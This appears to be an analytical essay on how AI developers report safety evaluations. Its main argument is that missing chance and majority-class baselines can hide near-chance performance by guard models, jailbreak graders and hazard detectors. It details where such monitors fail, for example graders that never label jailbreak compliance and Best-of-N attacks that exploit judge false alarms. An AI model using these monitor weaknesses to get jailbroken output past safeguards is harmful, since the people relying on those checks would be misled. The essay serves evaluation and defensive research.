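*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* raises the broader objection that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often publish results that look strong, yet conclude that their models' capabilities aren't too dangerous. The companies usually don't explain why such results indicate safety, it argues, especially for biological threats.

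A chance baseline can't show whether a model's knowledge is dangerous. If a model scores 70% on a four-option test, its chance-adjusted accuracy is 0.60, which shows that it knows a good deal, but judging the danger requires a threshold or a comparison with people. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticises Google DeepMind for concluding that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous cyber capabilities without stating what score would imply safety or comparing the model with human performance.

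A developer's conclusion may be right even if the argument for it is weak. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* accepts that a Meta model had no dangerous cyber capabilities but rejects Meta's claim that its evaluations had ruled them out.

The post also objects to giving models a single attempt at tasks in AI research and development. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only such evaluation, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Part of such a rise on a multiple-choice test would be luck, because guessing also scores higher with more attempts. But a system that can't do a demanding engineering task should stay near zero however often it tries, so the increase here is better evidence of what the model can do.

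Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often. If attempts are independent, such a model would score 10% under a single-attempt rule and 65% under the any-of-ten rule. *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals* favours the older any-of-ten rule, but acknowledges that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees. If developers reported both figures, readers would not have to choose between the two rules.

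Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological-risk tests in earlier model cards. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these the only results that outsiders can clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. For the other tests, readers have too little information to know what a result means.

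In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, people used the model on demanding scenarios, and experts graded their reports. According to system card passages that thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

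These figures address what people could achieve without the model, which is the right baseline for this kind of test, but they are estimates by participants and graders. A control group given the same task without the model would measure that baseline directly. The groups are also small, so 13 of 16 (81%) has a 95% confidence interval from about 54% to 96%. Agreement that the model saved time doesn't mean the resulting plans are workable, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

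**Missing thresholds.** thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the company's second biology threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but he asks what higher number would have crossed it. He asks the same about the company's cybersecurity threshold. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, though he thinks the decisions are usually good.

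Anthropic gives some reasons beyond the scores. It says that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, and that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Overcoming them would presumably count towards crossing the threshold. This partly answers thezvi's question, but an outside reader still can't tell how much improvement would be enough.

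Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development is more specific, because it refers to a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic stated that it did not believe internal use of Mythos 5.2 was doubling the pace of its overall progress. A published interval let readers challenge that conclusion. thezvi cites an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The result was 2 or higher in 32 of 100 refits of the calculation.

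Under equivalence testing, the data would have to rule out a factor of 2 to support Anthropic's statement. They don't, but they also don't show that the factor is at least 2, so the result is inconclusive. thezvi goes further and argues that Anthropic should treat the threshold as met. The speed-up estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also concerns a later internal model, although thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

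The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models.

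## Whether omitted baselines conceal near-chance performance

A developer that reports 95% accuracy for its detector, without the share of unsafe transcripts, has told the truth. But its readers can't distinguish that detector from one that never flags anything. The claim that such reports conceal near-chance performance rests on three premises:

1. The raw score looks good.
2. A procedure without the ability would score about the same on the same items.
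3. The report doesn't let the reader work that out.

"Near-chance" here means close to the score of any procedure that lacks the ability being tested, including constant answers and trivial policies. Concealment refers to the effect on readers, whether or not anyone intended it, so a developer who never calculated the baseline misleads readers as much as one who calculated it and left it out.

All three premises have to be true of the same result, and often they aren't. *BraveGuard* (2026) tested guard models on recorded sessions in which AI agents operate a computer. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, existing guards averaged 38.79% accuracy. In a two-way judgement, always giving the more common answer scores at least 50%, so these guards did worse than that baseline. But 38.79% doesn't look like a good score even without the baseline, so the first premise fails and nothing is concealed.

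### What accuracy guarantees about recall

The second premise can be true even of a very high accuracy. Suppose a detector has accuracy A on N items, of which a share p is unsafe. It makes (1 − A)N errors, and in the worst case every error is a missed unsafe item. Since there are pN unsafe items, the detector misses at most a share (1 − A)/p of them. Therefore

recall ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/p,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The table gives the guaranteed recall for three accuracies. It includes an unsafe share of 7.2%, the natural rate in the Taiwanese data that *TWGuard* (2026) used to train a guard model.

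| Unsafe share p | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 7.2% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rules out a detector that flags nothing only if there are fewer errors than unsafe items. At 95% accuracy with 5% unsafe items, recall could be anything from 0 to 1, because the errors could all be misses or all be false alarms. If a report gives 95% accuracy without the base rate, readers can't exclude this case, so they can't infer a minimum recall. With 7.2% unsafe items, as in TWGuard, accuracy would have to be 99.3% to guarantee a recall of 0.90.

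*StepGuard* (2026) tests guard models on individual steps of agent sessions. On one set, TS-Bench-Dojo, Qwen3-Guard has an F1 of 0.0 but an accuracy of 71.2%, calculated from the published averages. An F1 of zero means that the guard correctly flagged no unsafe steps, so all its correct answers were about safe ones. At least 71.2% of the steps must therefore be safe, and a guard that never flagged anything would be at least as accurate. *StepGuard* prints F1 beside accuracy, though, so its results don't conceal the guard's failure.

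As with the silent and working detectors, accuracy can put a useless detector ahead of a useful one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) measured how well models recognise failures in robot tasks. The last column shows what their accuracy would be if 5% of the cases were failures:

| Model | Failures recognised | Non-failures recognised | Accuracy at 5% failures (calculated) |
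|---|---|---|---|
| Never report a failure | 0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| RoboBrain2.5 | 1.6% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Gemini | 56.4% | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 38.1% |

RoboBrain2.5 would have the highest accuracy while missing more than 98% of failures.

A grader can beat the majority-class baseline and still fail to detect any replies that comply with a jailbreak attempt. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders sort the same 900 replies to jailbreak attempts into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 replies (14.2%) compliant. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with it on 78.0% of all replies but labelled none compliant. High agreement didn't guarantee that a grader could identify compliant replies, because they made up a smaller share of the total than the 22.0%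 on which the two graders disagreed.

Always answering "refusal" would have matched the reference on 71.6% of replies. Llama-3.1-8B has a skill score of 0.23 against that baseline and a kappa of 0.45. Its overall agreement is therefore better than chance, but its performance is near chance on the one label that shows whether a jailbreak worked. Reporting the count for each label would have revealed this problem, but reporting the majority-class baseline would not.

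### What readers can work out for themselves

Whether the third premise holds depends on what else the report contains. Readers can sometimes recover a baseline, or at least a limit on it, from figures that the developer published for another purpose:

| The report gives | The reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Number of options and marking rule | The chance level |
| Accuracy and class counts | The majority-class baseline |
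| Accuracy A, precision P and recall R | The unsafe share: (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P) |
| Agreement and kappa | A minimum for the constant grader's agreement: (agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) |
| F1 and false-alarm rate f | The most that random flagging at rate f could score at any base rate: 2f / (1 + f) |
| F1 alone | The unsafe share at which always answering "unsafe" would match it: F1 / (2 − F1) |
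| Accuracy alone, on a private yes/no test | Only that some constant answer scores at least 50% |

The third row works for any detector that makes at least one error and flags at least one unsafe item. For example, *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 has 90.0% accuracy, 84.7% precision and 97.6% recall on ATBench, a set of 500 recorded agent sessions. These figures imply an unsafe share of 50%, which matches the published split of 250 safe and 250 unsafe sessions.

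Agreement and kappa can show that a high figure is well above the baseline. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check whether answers contained the unsafe information requested in the question. On 100 answers, the model agreed with one human annotator 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. The formula gives a minimum of (0.96 − 0.92) / 0.08, or 50%, for the constant grader's score. With agreement this high, the actual score can't be much above that minimum, so the 96% is a strong result. For Llama-3.1-8B in Bin Safi's test, the same formula gives a minimum of 60%, well below the constant grader's actual 71.6%.

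F1 is harder to interpret by itself. An F1 of 0.70 is no better than always answering "unsafe" if 54% of the items are unsafe, and an F1 of 0.90 is no better if 82% are. Averaging F1 across several benchmarks makes the baseline even harder to infer. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares guard models by their average F1 over nine benchmarks. If one benchmark had 20% unsafe items and another had 80%, always answering "unsafe" would average 0.61 over the two. Readers couldn't work out that baseline from a model's average F1 alone, but they could count the labels if the benchmarks are public.

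Reporting one more number alongside F1 can be enough to rule out near-chance performance. *TRACE* (2026) calls F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", which is too generous, but the paper also reports the false-alarm rate. Random flagging with a 10% false-alarm rate can't reach an F1 above 0.18, whatever the base rate. A guard with a low false-alarm rate and a high F1 must therefore be able to tell safe content from unsafe.

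Sometimes readers know the baseline but still can't judge how well a detector works. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports recall of 0.86 and 0.92 on two outside tests that consist mostly of anomalous agent sessions. A detector that flagged every session would have a recall of 1. On balanced synthetic data, the model's F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 is well above the 0.67 for flagging everything, so it can tell anomalous sessions from normal ones there. The recall figures don't show whether it can do so on the outside tests, because recall doesn't count false alarms.

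Readers can't recover a shortcut baseline from published figures, since finding one, such as the longest-option rule on WMDP, takes access to the questions.

A baseline that could be calculated from published figures may not help someone who reads only the summary of a system card. Few such readers will work out the unsafe share, even if all the necessary figures are in an appendix 150 pages later. The third premise is therefore true for more readers than the table suggests.

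### Results that need no rescue

The argument that omitted baselines conceal near-chance performance fails for scores near the ceiling of a balanced test. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on ATBench, far above the about 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Readers who know that the test is roughly balanced can rule out that explanation for the score even if the report omits the base rate.

Omitting a baseline usually doesn't conceal near-chance performance on free-text tasks either, because a system without the ability scores close to zero. The exceptions are questions with few plausible answers, scorers that accept vague replies, and safety tests in which doing nothing counts as a pass.

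Omitting the baseline does less harm when two models are compared on the same test, because rescaling both scores against the same baseline doesn't change which is higher. A developer can therefore report that one model is better at virology than another without stating the chance level. But such a comparison is reliable only if all procedures that lack the tested ability score about the same. On a test with 5% unsafe items, always answering "safe" beats always answering "unsafe" by 90 percentage points of accuracy, though neither procedure can distinguish safe items from unsafe ones. RoboBrain2.5's lead over GPT-5.5 in the robot example comes from the same flaw. Balanced accuracy would correctly rank GPT-5.5 higher, with 0.72 against 0.51.

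### Guards and graders compared with frontier models

Near-chance knowledge scores now come mainly from small or older models. In the data that Wang and colleagues compiled, Mistral-Nemo's reported score on the four-option science test GPQA is 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while DeepSeek-V3's is 59.1%. The models in Reflection AI's report also score far above chance on WMDP chemistry. Omitting the chance level can make frontier models seem to know more than they do, but it rarely conceals near-chance performance.

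Guard models are a different matter. These are some of *AgentDoG*'s results on ATBench, with the two constant answers added:

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Always "safe" | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 99.2% | 66.3% |
| NemoGuard | 49.9% | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 50.9% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.3% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
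| PolyGuard | 73.8% | 87.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B's F1 of 66.3% is slightly below the score from always answering "unsafe", though it could be mistaken for moderate ability without that baseline. The model also called nearly every record unsafe on R-Judge.

Near-chance accuracy doesn't always mean that a model is guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored near chance and flagged only 17 sessions, but all 17 were unsafe. Flagging 17 sessions at random would produce that result less than once in 100,000 attempts. The guard evidently recognises some kind of danger, but one that rarely occurs in these sessions. *HazardAuditor* (2026), which compares guards on ATBench and two similar sets, warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that high precision means good coverage when a model rarely flags anything.

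The main cause seems to be a mismatch between guard and test, not the guard's size. *AgentDoG* points out that developers built many of these guards for single prompts and short conversations, not long agent sessions. The most accurate guard in the table has 4 billion parameters and was trained on agent sessions. In *BraveGuard*, guards trained for computer-use sessions reached 82.38% on the sessions where existing guards averaged 38.79%. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) attributes Llama-Guard-3-1B's F1 of 0 to its 14 safety categories, which don't include the prompt injections in the test.

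The top ATBench scores may be somewhat inflated. GPT-5.2 was one of four models whose votes helped set the labels, although people checked the disputed cases. AgentDoG's training data came from the same generation process as the test data, but used different tools.

The evidence on graders is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from models under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, many judges scored close to 50%. One of them, JailJudge, had areas under the ROC curve between 0.48 and 0.64 on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack, where random scores would get 0.5.

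This test was unusually hard because people labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. A judge that always matched StrongREJECT would classify every output as harmful and score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, even if both judges did well on ordinary replies. The result shows that judges are poor at correcting each other's false positives, not that they perform at chance in general.

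Stronger graders on clearer tasks do much better. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa of 0.90 to 0.92 in *RAG-Safety-Bench* is close to the 0.94 between the two human annotators. The model had a written summary of the unsafe answer to compare against, which most jailbreak graders lack. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall and from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

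Size alone doesn't determine how well a grader performs either. In Bin Safi's test, gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time, recognised 119 of the 128 replies labelled compliant in the reference. It reasons before answering, while the graders that failed answered with a single word.

Near-chance performance is therefore a bigger risk for detectors, graders and guards than for frontier models' knowledge scores. The risk still applies to frontier models, since GPT-5.5 missed almost half of the robot failures. A weak grader can also make their safety results unreliable.

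### Overstated safeguards and overstated dangers

An omitted baseline can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. The direction depends on whether the reported score is supposed to be high:

| Result without a baseline | Procedure that would match or beat it | What readers overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a detector when unsafe items are rare | Never flag anything | The safeguard |
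| Refusal rate on harmful requests only | Refuse everything | The model's judgement |
| Low jailbreak rate from a grader that misses compliance | Call no reply compliant | The safeguard |
| Score on a test of hazardous knowledge | Guess, or choose the longest option | The danger |
| High attack success from a grader with false alarms | Call every reply harmful | The danger |

Bin Safi's test shows how much a safeguard's effectiveness can be overstated. A developer who used Llama-3.1-8B as the grader would report that none of the 900 jailbreak attempts succeeded. The success rate is 14.2% according to the reference grader, 19.9% according to Claude Opus 5, and 28.2% according to human labels on a small sample, weighted to represent all 900 replies. The true rate is uncertain, but none of these three estimates is close to zero.

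*A Coin Flip for Safety* found errors in the other direction. Some attacks generate many replies and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. One of these, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it is almost certain to flag at least one in 10,000, so the baseline success rate is close to 100% even for a model that never complies.

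The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction can only lower a rate, because it removes false alarms without adding the harmful replies that the judge missed. Rates from a judge like Llama-3.1-8B in Bin Safi's test would need to be corrected upward.

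A developer who overestimates a safeguard may release a model whose harmful replies nobody notices. Overestimating a danger can lead to restrictions on legitimate research or make successful unlearning look like a failure. A company gains little by making its own model look more dangerous, so the argument shouldn't depend on intent.

### Whether a baseline is the right number to add

One could accept all of this and still think that developers should spend their effort on human baselines and decision thresholds, because a model can be far above every trivial policy and still not be safe enough. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4 Turbo, which failed 0.6% of copyright tests on one benchmark. They combined that rate with rough estimates of how often such requests occur, how often they lead to legal action and how much each case costs. For a platform with about 3.6 million queries a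 year, the expected annual liability was around $10,000, and the company could not judge from any baseline whether that is acceptable.

The objection is right for decisions about release, but human comparisons need a baseline too. If novices and a model both score 26% on a four-option test, the model has "matched human performance" even though neither has shown any knowledge. A threshold has the same problem if guessing or a shortcut would exceed it. The baseline is also usually far cheaper than a human study.

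Skill scores can also mislead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because kappa works poorly when labels are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further, arguing that correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when the true labels are known, and favors balanced accuracy for choosing judges.

These are good reasons not to publish a skill score alone, but they don't justify omitting the baseline. A developer can print it beside the raw score and let readers decide which correction to apply, if any.

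The remaining complaint is that baselines would clutter system cards, which are already long. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, has 28 criteria. Baselines would add little for open-ended engineering tasks, where readers can assume the baseline is near zero. They are most useful for yes/no judgements, F1 scores, refusal rates and private tests, where readers can't work out the baseline themselves.

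Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader used each label, which requires no human labelling or further runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts are 720 refusals, 180 evasions, 0 compliant replies and 0 gibberish. A reader who sees these counts beside the 78.0% agreement knows to check the 180 evasions by hand.
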